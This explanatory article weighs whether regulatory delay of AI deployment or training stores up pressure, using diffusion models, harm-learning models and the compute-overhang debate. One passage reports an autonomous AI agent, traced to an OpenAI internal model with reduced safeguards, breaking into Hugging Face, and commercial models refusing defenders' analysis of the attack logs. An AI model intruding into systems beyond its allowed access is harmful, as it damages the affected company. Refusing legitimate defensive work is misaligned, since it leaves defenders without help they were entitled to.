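# Does regulatory delay of AI deployment build up pressure that is released abruptly?

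## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Regulatory delay of AI deployment is how much later people begin to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of a law, an official review or a government order. Deployment means putting a trained system to work. Training is the earlier stage, in which a developer builds the system, or model, by running large amounts of data through many computer chips. Such delays already happen. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the governance institute GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 cases in which a model reached the European Union or Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56.

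Supporters of regulatory delays say they lower risk by giving time to test a system and prepare for its effects. Critics say a delay lets the risk build up. Suppose a company has a model that can keep a small firm's books, and a new law bars the public from using it for two years. The company's engineers keep improving the model, and when the law lapses they release a far better version than the one the law stopped. Every firm that would have signed up during those two years can now sign up in the same week. On this account, the law has turned a slow change, to which accountants and tax offices could have adjusted gradually, into a sudden one. On the rival account, adoption is still gradual, because firms have to hear of the product, trust it, connect it to their records and retrain their staff, which takes them about as long as it would have two years earlier.

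### Delaying development, delaying deployment

The law in this example delays the deployment of models but not their development. A delay of development stops or slows the training of new models, but people can still use existing ones. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused the training of its most capable models and joined its rival Anthropic in a pledge to slow development (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These steps were voluntary rather than required by regulation, but a legal pause on development would halt the same work.

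What accumulates during a delay depends on whether training or deployment stops. If training pauses, models stay as good as they were, while the chips for training the next ones keep getting better and more plentiful. If deployment is barred, models keep improving while public use of them stays the same. These effects are never fully separate, because a company that cannot sell a model loses the revenue and user feedback that would have helped fund and guide its successor, so a long bar on deployment slows development too.

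Deployment can also be external or internal. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it does real work. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Companies commonly use their best models internally first. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

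Most legal obligations begin at external release. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill of 2025, the government could enforce nothing against a system that stayed inside its company. Laws in California and New York do mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that these laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. This gap matters to the claim about stored pressure because a company barred only from deploying a model externally can still use it to develop the next one. By early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reported that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. If that is right, a ban on external deployment would limit use far more than capability.

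### Overhang and pent-up demand

An overhang is the gap between what is in use now and what could quickly be in use if a constraint went away. People use the word for two largely unrelated gaps.

A compute overhang is a gap in computing power that grows while a rule restricts AI training. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the course of AI, describes the standard scenario, which it calls "hardware overhang". In this scenario, governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips have improved in the meantime, so developers can immediately train models with far more computing power than before, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to their old trend. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen, but others disagree. The scenario concerns a halt to development, so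 no such overhang arises in the bookkeeping example, where the company never stops training.

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from it at scale. To indicate its size, the company reports that its typical "power user" uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. This overhang exists even though no rule restricts the typical user. A regulatory delay can widen it, but ending the delay removes only the part that the delay caused.

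Pent-up demand is use that people would have chosen earlier had the rule allowed it, and it does not always last until the rule is lifted. A shop that wanted an AI bookkeeping model in the first year of a ban did its accounts some other way and will not redo them when the ban ends, so it wants one subscription, as it would have anyway. A hospital with two years of unsorted records still has that work to do. The shop's demand arrives on the same date as everyone else's, but only work that waited, like the hospital's, adds to total use afterward.

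### Five conditions for an abrupt release

A release is abrupt when use climbs much faster after the rule ends than it would have without the delay. This requires that delayed deployments accumulate, the rule is the binding constraint on use, workarounds allow little use during the delay, officials lift the rule quickly and fully, and supply can expand quickly.

What builds up during a delay may be better models, waiting customers or both. It grows automatically only if the things that add to it continue as before. AI Impacts raises this doubt about chips, since AI is a major part of the chip market and a ban on AI progress would probably slow chip progress too. The same reasoning applies to a ban on deployment, because a large company with other products can pay for two more years of improvements to a model it isn't allowed to sell, but a start-up with one product may have to close.

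The binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would by itself raise use; removing any other obstacle changes little. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warns against mistaking capability for deployment, because the surrounding systems, costs, governance and habits may keep a working model from being used. If small firms keep their records on paper, ending the ban on the bookkeeping model does little for them. In nine of GovAI's 68 cases, the main obstacle was something other than regulation, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language, so repeal alone would not have brought those releases forward. The binding constraint can also change during a delay. A rule that hardly mattered while the model was poor may become the only obstacle once the model is good.

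Workarounds let the stock out early. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on a broad index of capabilities, the web version reached the EU 71 days after the United States. The API, which programmers use to build the model into their own products, opened in both places at once, so European companies could build on the model and sell what they built throughout the delay. The company in the example might get around a ban on external deployment in a similar way, by keeping the model to itself and selling finished accounts. A longer delay stores up more but also gives people more time to find a way round it.

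How the rule ends matters as much as how long it lasts. AI Impacts argues that governments seldom repeal a ban outright, because the coalition that won it is still there when it comes up for renewal and the industry that opposed it has less money than before. It also argues that some restrictions usually survive, as they did after biologists temporarily halted recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974. A waiver, which temporarily suspends a rule, may produce a weaker response than a repeal, because a firm that expects the rule to return has less reason to reorganise its work. Officials or companies can also spread out whatever has built up through a staged release, in which they make a system available to successively larger groups with checks between stages.

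Of the conditions, supply seems the easiest for software to meet, because copying a program costs almost nothing. But running a large model for millions of new customers takes chips, and judging by OpenAI's figure for power users, the load depends heavily on how those customers use it. People are slower to return than machines or money. AI Impacts expects that investors might return soon after a ban, but that students will have chosen other fields and experienced workers will have left. This applies most to a halt in development. If only deployment is barred, the developer still has its staff, and the shortage is more likely to be among the people who install the system and train its users.

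If any one of the five fails completely, the release is gradual however well the others hold.

### Whether a fast release is a worse one

Even if a surge does occur, it may not leave people worse off than an earlier, steadier spread would have. AI Impacts gives two reasons to fear a surge after a pause in development. Safety researchers would have had less time to work with cutting-edge models, and society would have had less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived. Both reasons also apply to a ban on external deployment, except that researchers inside the company would still have the model, so only outsiders would lose time.

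The months of delay can also be useful. A developer can find and fix faults before the public uses the model, and others can prepare for its release. A US executive order of June 2026, for example, includes a plan to give selected partners early access to the strongest models so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure before a wider release.

The claim depends largely on whether people can prepare for a technology beforehand or adapt only by using it. Tax offices may discover the typical errors of AI bookkeeping only when real returns come in, in which case a two-year delay teaches them little. The same delay helps software companies much more, because they can repair security holes before attackers have the tool that finds them. The claim also depends on the type of harm. Job losses do more harm when they outpace retraining, so the speed of deployment matters.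 The number of errors in individual accounts depends on how many firms use the model and how good it is, and is the same whether those firms adopted it over one year or three.

### No surge, catch-up and overshoot

What follows a delay should be compared with the no-delay path, the estimated course of adoption without the regulatory delay. Suppose that without the law, another 10% of all small firms would have adopted the bookkeeping model each year, and that the law holds use at zero until the end of the second year. These invented figures show the share of firms using the model under three outcomes.

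| End of year | No-delay path | No surge | Catch-up | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (law lapses) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 55% |

If there is no surge after the delay, use grows about as fast as it would have without the delay, or more slowly, and stays behind. Catch-up is unusually fast growth that brings use back towards the no-delay path. Overshoot is growth that carries use above that path. It may be brief, as when customers clear a backlog. If it lasts, something besides the end of the rule has probably changed.

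The raw figures after a repeal are not enough to distinguish these outcomes. In the table, a jump from zero to 10% in a year is the case with no surge, because 10 points a year was the ordinary pace, although the jump looks dramatic. Recognising catch-up or overshoot requires knowing both how high use would have stood without the delay and how fast it would have risen.

Nobody ever observes the no-delay path, and each way of estimating it has a weakness. One way is to extend the trend from before the rule, but this can give badly wrong estimates. AI Impacts gives the example of the cost of building American nuclear plants, which fell in the early 1960s and then rose as safety regulation tightened. Extending the 1963 to 1966 trend to the present makes plants about a million times cheaper than they are, while advocates of lighter regulation hope for a factor of ten. Almost any recovery would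 look like a failure to catch up with that trend, and AI Impacts itself thinks the trend would probably not have lasted so long. A new AI product has even less history to extend, and often none.

Another way is to compare with a place that had no such rule, as GovAI does when it compares European release dates with American ones. This works well for release dates but less well for the amount of use, because Europeans and Americans may take up the same product at different speeds for reasons unrelated to law, and a ban in one market can change what the developer does in the other. Another problem is that governments tend to lift a rule when demand for what it forbids is rising, or when an emergency makes it urgent, and either would increase use even without the repeal.

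### Forms of delay for AI

The forms of delay that governments now use or propose for AI differ in what they hold back and how they end. The lightest is pre-release review. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier, unsigned draft had set 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. For a developer that takes part, the review amounts to a short, fixed waiting period before release.

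The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system exists in practice. Conner's evidence includes the export controls (legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners) that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank opposes the administration and "licensing" is its word, but OpenAI itself announced the restriction and the reason for it. In October, the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

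Approval is the stricter form, because a release stays illegal until an official permits it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals before the US Congress in December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would delay development too.

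A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, provides for fixed-term suspensions. Its July 2026 version, since revised, would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Such an order could end overnight and in full, but little pressure would build up in 90 days unless officials kept renewing it.

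## Economic models of delayed adoption

A law or an official order can set the date when people may start using an AI system. How fast they adopt it after that date depends on what makes people adopt new products, which marketing researchers and economists have modelled for decades. In some of their models a late start speeds up adoption, while in others it only delays it.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published the best-known of these models in 1969 to describe first purchases of durable goods such as televisions. Two influences act on a person who has not yet bought. External influence, such as advertising, is equally strong however many people already own the product. Internal influence, such as word of mouth, grows with the number of owners. Together they give

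dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the eventual market that has adopted, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. The parameters p and q are the strengths of external and internal influence. The first bracket is the rate at which people without the product adopt it, and the second is the share of people still without it. At launch F is zero, so only external influence brings in buyers. As more people own the product, qF grows and adoption speeds up, until so few people remain that it slows again. F plotted over time is an S-shaped curve.

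Past products have averaged roughly p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. If small firms took up the AI bookkeeping model at those values, about 4% of the market would adopt in the first year. Adoption would peak a little over six years after launch, when about 11% of the market would be adopting each year and nearly half the firms would have signed up.

If a law bars the model for five years and changes nothing else, no firm uses it, so no firm can recommend it, and F is still zero when the law lapses. Adoption then follows the same curve five years late, with the same 11% peak, so the delay has built up no pressure.

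The result is different if, during the five years, firms read about the model, see foreign firms using it and decide to buy as soon as they can. One way to represent this is to raise p from 0.03 to 0.20, so that roughly a fifth of the remaining firms adopt each year without prompting from other users. The peak adoption rate doubles to about 22% of the market a year and comes about a year after the law lapses. About 3.5 years after the law lapses, use overtakes the level it would have reached without the delay.

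| Years after the law lapses | No-delay path | Delay that only shifts the curve | Delay with firms waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 4% | 21% |
| 2 | 55% | 9% | 43% |
| 3 | 65% | 15% | 62% |
| 4 | 74% | 23% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 33% | 86% |

Most of the extra speed is catch-up. The overshoot never exceeds about five percentage points and shrinks as both paths approach full adoption.

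These numbers are illustrative. The averages come mainly from household goods, and 0.20 is an assumption. The example exaggerates later growth by keeping p at 0.20 indefinitely, although the firms that had been waiting would soon all have bought. But it may understate adoption by holding the size of the market fixed, since five years of improvements might attract firms that would never have wanted the original model.

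### Adoption faster than institutions can adapt

Fast adoption does harm only if something else cannot keep up with it. Suppose that tax offices, courts and training colleges can adjust to new users at a rate a, measured as a share of the market per year. Adoption up to that rate does no harm, and everything beyond it counts:

harm = ∫ max(0, dF/dt − a) dt

The integral sums, over all years, the adoption that exceeded what institutions could absorb. With *a* at 15% a year, adoption without delay never exceeds it, because it peaks at only 11%. A delay that only shifts the curve does no harm either, because the peak is the same. If firms have been waiting, adoption starts at 20% a year and stays above 15% for about three years and four months. By then 67% of the market has adopted, while institutions could have absorbed only 50%, leaving an excess of about 17% of the market.

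If institutions use the delay to raise their capacity, a, from 15% to 25%, the excess falls to zero, because adoption peaks at 22%. Mild waiting also produces no excess. With a still at 15%, adoption exceeds capacity only if p rises above about 0.10, more than three times its ordinary value.

The formula assumes that institutions make no progress while there are no users, so a five-year delay leaves them no readier unless a rises. If they could instead prepare for 15% of the market in each year of the delay, they would be ready for 75% of it when the law lapsed and for the rest within two years, well ahead of the users. The pessimistic assumption fits whatever tax offices can learn only from real returns, and the optimistic one fits work they can do in advance, such as hiring.

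### Imitation or falling prices

In the Bass model, people adopt largely because others have. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) describes a rival explanation that doesn't require imitation. Buyers differ in income, needs and patience, and each buys once the price falls to what they are willing to pay. If most incomes are modest and a few are very high, as is usual, this also produces an S-shaped adoption curve.

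The two explanations can fit the same figures when a product is on free sale, but they predict different things under a ban. If people adopt by imitation, the process stops during the ban because there are no users to imitate. If they adopt when the price suits them, the number of willing buyers keeps growing unseen during the ban, provided that the developer keeps cutting its costs. When the ban ends, every firm willing to pay the current price can buy at once, which is the purest version of the claim that delay stores up pressure. In the bookkeeping example, use would jump from zero to the no-delay level of 33%, and almost all of that third would count as harm under the formula.

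Few products fit either explanation perfectly. A small firm may want both a lower price and word from another firm that the tax office accepted the accounts. The price can fall during a ban, but the firm will mostly have no other users to hear from unless firms in another country are using the model.

### Countries that started late

Marketing researchers have often found that a product spreads faster in countries that introduce it later, which Peres and colleagues call the lead-lag effect. Among other studies, they cite Takada and Jain (1991), which fitted Bass curves to sales of durable goods in four Pacific Rim countries. In *Learning effect in multinational diffusion of consumer durables*, Ganesh, Kumar and Subramaniam (1997) propose that the effect occurs because buyers in the late country learn from buyers in the early one.

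Extended versions of the Bass model include this learning as an extra term, δx, inside the first bracket, where x is the share of the early country's market that has adopted and δ is the strength of its influence abroad. Adoption abroad therefore has the same effect at home as a higher p, which allows a rough check on the value of 0.20. After five years on the no-delay path, 33% of a foreign market would be using the bookkeeping model. For those users to raise p from 0.03 to 0.20 on the day the law lapsed, δ would have to be about 0.51, which is stronger than the 0.38 assumed for word of mouth at home. A smaller δ would be enough later, as use abroad rose, but a strong effect on the first day seems to need another source of demand. For telehealth in 2020, that source was the pandemic, which arrived along with the Medicare waivers.

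The evidence for the lead-lag effect is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Multi-Market and Global Diffusion* (Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary, 1999), a review of the field, agrees that countries that start later generally seem to adopt faster, but it cites a 1993 study by Helsen, Jedidi and DeSarbo that found the opposite for several products. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary's own work on more than 150 countries found that earlier adoption by similar countries strongly affected when a country started adopting a technology, but did not affect how fast the technology then spread there.

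A country that starts late may also adopt quickly for reasons other than learning. Dekimpe and colleagues point out that it usually gets a better version of the product, which previous studies had ignored. This is a reason to take the lead-lag effect more seriously for AI, since a model that improves during a ban is a better product when the ban ends. Culture also affects adoption speed. Takada and Jain found stronger internal influence in Asian Pacific countries than in the United States, so some late starters might have been fast even without a delay. Gaps in the data, however, can hide a late country's advantage. If records begin some years after the product was introduced, the adoption curve starts at a high level, and an early country looks faster than it was.

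The speed of adoption can depend mostly on who makes the decision. Gabon, Gambia and Jamaica each installed digital telephone systems throughout their networks within a year of first adopting them, because one organisation decided for everybody. Adoption this sudden does not follow an S-shaped curve. Similarly, a company that supplies office software to thousands of firms could switch on an AI feature for all of them in one update. Lifting a ban that had held back that company might therefore lead to very abrupt adoption, even if individual firms would have adopted AI slowly.

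Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimate how 25 major technologies of the past two centuries spread through 139 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The adoption curves for different countries have much the same shape, but they differ in when they begin and in how high they run, which reflects how intensively a country ends up using the technology. Over the two centuries, the lag between rich and poor countries in receiving new technologies shrank, but the gap in how much they used them widened.

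If late adoption normally produced a surge, late adopters' curves should be steeper. The shape shared by early and late adopters suggests that they generally are not. But this result partly follows from Comin and Mestieri's assumption that each country has a fixed lag for each technology, so a country that starts 30 years behind always uses equipment 30 years behind the best. Their curves could fit well and still miss a few years of unusually fast growth at the beginning.

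Most of these countries were also late because they were poor or because sellers ignored them, and such obstacles seldom disappear suddenly. A legal ban, however, can end on a known date in a rich country with many willing buyers, so the cross-country record probably understates how fast a technology could spread after the repeal of a well-enforced ban. The record does show that a late start alone does not make a technology spread fast.

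### Waiting for evidence of a disaster

The models so far predict adoption but don't address how fast it should be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask what a government should want when a new technology might prove disastrous. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, in which case a disaster arrives at an unknown date and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

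Years without a disaster make a disaster less likely. If μ is the current probability that one is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output outweighs the expected loss. That loss is the yearly chance of disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by the damage that would result. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should therefore switch earlier than dangerous ones. The best adoption path is slow at first and then speeds up.

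In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it strikes, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. A more promising technology calls for slower adoption because it also becomes more dangerous, and because the output lost by waiting a few years is small compared with the high output possible later.

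In this model, then, a careful planner would speed up adoption after a long delay, because the technology would by then have proved fairly safe. Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, under which low-risk sectors adopt freely and high-risk sectors have to wait until a set date. On that date, every restricted firm that already wanted the technology would switch at once, so the sandbox could produce an abrupt release. The model does not count this as a harm, because it assumes that firms switch instantly and that disaster is the only danger. It can be used to show that a delay reduces the risk of disaster, but not to weigh the disruption of ending the delay suddenly.

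The conclusion depends on how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

### Learning about harm through use

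*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In the first of the model's two periods, the regulator chooses how widely people use AI, from not at all to everywhere. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of full use allowed in the first, so a ban reveals nothing.

Let b be the benefit per period from full use, d the damage if AI proves harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight the regulator gives to the second period. (Gans's δ has nothing to do with the influence of foreign buyers.) If users can give AI up again, full use in the first period is worth

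b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the trial, and the last is the benefit of continuing if the trial finds no harm. If b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 33%, while one who learns from use should allow it up to about 49%. The threshold is higher because a loss in the first period is worth risking to know what to do in the second.

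Irreversible adoption complicates this, because use reveals the harm but also locks it in. With the same invented numbers and a 30% chance of harm, a regulator who could not learn would allow full use, while one who learns from use should begin with about 59% of full use. At a 36% chance of harm, the regulator who cannot learn would allow none, and the one who learns should begin with about 44%. Learning therefore leads an optimist, meaning a regulator who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on present evidence, to allow less early use, and a moderate pessimist to allow more. Gans sets out the effect of learning on early adoption as follows.

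| How the regulator learns | Users can give AI up again | Users cannot give AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster | Optimist slower, pessimist faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist slower, pessimist no change |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a technology accumulates even if no one uses it, which Gans calls laboratory learning. Their case for delay requires both that evidence arrive while people wait and that adoption be hard to undo.

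The effect of a ban on external deployment depends on how regulators learn. If they learn only from use, they are as uncertain after a five-year ban as they were at the start, while the model awaiting release has become more powerful. This is the strongest reason in these economic models to think that delay builds up risk as well as demand. If regulators learn in the laboratory, the five years make the release safer, however many people rush to adopt.

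Gans thinks laboratory tests work where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as drugs and building materials do, but work less well where AI changes human behaviour. A test can show whether a tutoring model gives correct answers, but not whether a generation of students will stop trying, or will find better ways to learn once their teachers have adjusted. Regulators can also choose something between a ban and full use. Gans suggests that, over more than two periods, even a pessimistic regulator might allow a little use at first and expand it if no harm appears, much as companies have released AI models in stages.

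Spending on limiting harm, such as better cybersecurity or retraining for displaced workers, reduces d. If regulators learn through use, a lower d weakens the case for rushing adoption because they gain less from an early warning. If they learn in the laboratory and adoption is irreversible, a lower d allows faster adoption.

### Who is still waiting when a model is released

Gans's regulator can control everyone's use of AI. In practice, withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for open-weight release, in which anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model independently. While the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies look for substitutes. They can steal weights, train a copy on another model's answers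 or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders, such as small companies and volunteer software maintainers, also look for substitutes, but often with less money and fewer options.

In Commey's analysis, attackers and defenders each find substitutes for the restricted model at a constant rate λ, so the share of a group still without one after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After a two-year restriction, about 15% of attackers and 25% of defenders would still lack a substitute. If both groups can use the model equally well, releasing it then would therefore add more to defenders' capability. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

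By this formula, the longer the restriction lasts, the fewer people in either group gain anything new on the day of release. The exception is opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill and money to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so nearly all of them are still waiting when the restriction ends. An abrupt release of an open-weight model would therefore greatly increase what amateur criminals can do but add little for a well-funded spy agency.

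Commey compares four policies: keeping the model behind the developer's controls, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, releasing it at once with safeguards built in, and releasing it with almost none. In the baseline, the best policy is early access for about 1.7 years, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Early access helps only if defenders finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute. In one example, defenders take two years on average and attackers only three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one at most 11.1%. The success of any delay meant for preparation likewise depends on how fast people prepare, not on how long the delay lasts.

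The ranking of policies is sensitive to the input values. Across 2,048 combinations of values, release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. Widening the range of values raised controlled access's share to 32%, and narrowing it lowered that share to 8%. Commey chose the values to illustrate the mechanisms, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

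Data on some of these quantities are beginning to appear. Commey cites the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. Delaying one closed model by a year might therefore do little to hold back organisations that can run those open models. But most small defenders could not run Kimi K3, for example, even though they can download it, because Moonshot, its Chinese developer, recommends using at least 64 specialised chips.

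That same month, restrictions on commercial AI models hindered the defenders in a cyberattack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff instead analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, which was being tested with reduced safeguards, as the main cause of the intrusion. Commey cautions that the case does not show that releasing more models publicly would have prevented the attack. It does show why we can learn little about who lacked access to a model from how long it stayed off the market.

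## Arguments and simulations about pausing or slowing AI

The economic models describe people waiting to use a finished product, but the compute overhang argument, the best-known argument that delay stores up pressure in AI, concerns rules that stop developers from training larger models. In late 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal limit on how soon companies may use new models to build newer ones, and researchers simulated how much time the limit would gain.

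### The compute overhang argument

The argument starts with a cap on training, such as the one Barnett (2026) describes in detail in *The Closing Window*. Under that plan, governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let people go on using existing models. While a cap lasts, chips improve, as in the AI Impacts scenario, researchers find algorithms that need less computing for the same result, and companies become willing to spend more on a single model. When the cap ends, a developer can put all these gains into one training run, and capability jumps.

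In an online debate, one opponent of a pause estimated how large a jump could follow three years of pausing. The estimate assumes that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics chip ran AI models four times as well as its predecessor. One such improvement a year would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing for the same money. If algorithms improved at least as fast, they would multiply that by another 64, to 4,096. If the largest budgets also doubled every year, the total would grow another 8 times, to about 32,000. According to the same opponent, the hardware gain alone would be larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released almost three years apart.

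The hardware factor is too high. Nvidia released the RTX 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025, so a generation takes a little over two years. At a fourfold gain per generation, chips would become about seven times better for the money in three years. The doubling of budgets is harder to check separately, but the combined increase from hardware and spending, 512 times, can be compared with the growth of total computing power. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, uses a projection of about 180% a year. That is 2.8 times a year, or 22 times in three years.

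Barnett reports estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The opponent's figure of 4 a year is near the bottom of that range.

| Factor over three years | Opponent's calculation | At recent growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (better chips and more spending) | 512 times | 22 times |
| Algorithms | 64 times | 27 to 216,000 times |
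| Total | about 32,000 times | about 600 to 4.7 million times |

Sixty-fold progress three years in a row is hard to believe, so the top of the range deserves little weight. The opponent's own factor of 64 for algorithms gives a total of about 1,400. The original figure could be right only if algorithms improve much faster than the opponent assumed.

Developers would also have had these chips, algorithms and budgets after three years without a cap. So even in the opponent's calculation, capability returns to the no-delay path and does not rise above it. The opponent's objection is that three years of progress would arrive in the months it takes to train one model.

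### What a cap holds back

The size of the jump also depends on how governments write the cap. If they fix it at a set amount of computing, developers can still use better algorithms in models trained below it, so the public gets those gains while the cap is in force. Barnett points out that governments would then have to lower the threshold, because a model trained within the old limit could become dangerous. Lowering it holds capability down but stores up the algorithmic gains. Governments can avoid this buildup by restricting the research too, and Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

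The table applies the opponent's factors to the three policies. Effective computing is the computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and it equals 1 at the start of the cap.

| Policy for three years | Best model just before the cap ends | Best model possible afterwards | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 64 | 32,768 | 512 times |
| Cap lowered to hold capability constant | 1 | 32,768 | 32,768 times |
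| Fixed cap and no algorithmic progress | 1 | 512 | 512 times |

A fixed cap and a cap with a research ban produce the same jump, but under the research ban the jump starts and ends 64 times lower. The strictest cap on training without limits on research produces by far the largest jump. This kind of cap builds up pressure because it restricts training but not research.

### Whether the inputs keep growing

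All of these figures assume that a pause would not slow growth in the inputs, but defenders of a pause reply that it would. AI Impacts' doubt about chips applies to the other inputs too. If nobody could train larger models, companies would also build fewer factories and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. However much money is available, a factory has to exist before it can make chips, and a data centre needs those chips before anyone can train a model there. An overhang of this type could take almost as long to use up as the same progress would have taken without a pause.

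In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause on the grounds that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period without money or interest in which only the slow general improvement of chips would continue. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task, and wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This objection is hard to combine with the fear of a sudden jump, because a pause that drives investors away would leave little built-up pressure to release.

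The reply is that a realistic pause would be narrow. If only the largest training runs were capped, companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and hobbyists and researchers would keep making those models cheaper to run. Newcomers might even invest more because the leading companies could no longer pull ahead, which would leave more firms ready to train large models when the cap ended.

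Defenders of a pause took the 2023 shortage of AI chips as a sign that hardware would also hold developers back after a pause. Opponents replied that because manufacturers could not meet demand, they would sell every chip even if a few companies stopped buying for training. Which side is right depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from research on more capable models and how quickly other uses could replace it.

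*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. If real companies look like this, halting capabilities research would eliminate most of their current chip use. But customers may want far more computing than companies now supply. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use so much computing that customers need all the capacity companies are building. On that view, a narrow pause would hardly reduce chip orders, and most of the opponent's factor for computing power would remain.

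### Time with powerful models

Some people argue that a jump does harm mainly by reducing the time safety researchers have with the strongest models. They say researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, so three years with old models are worth less than a few months with each of several stronger ones.

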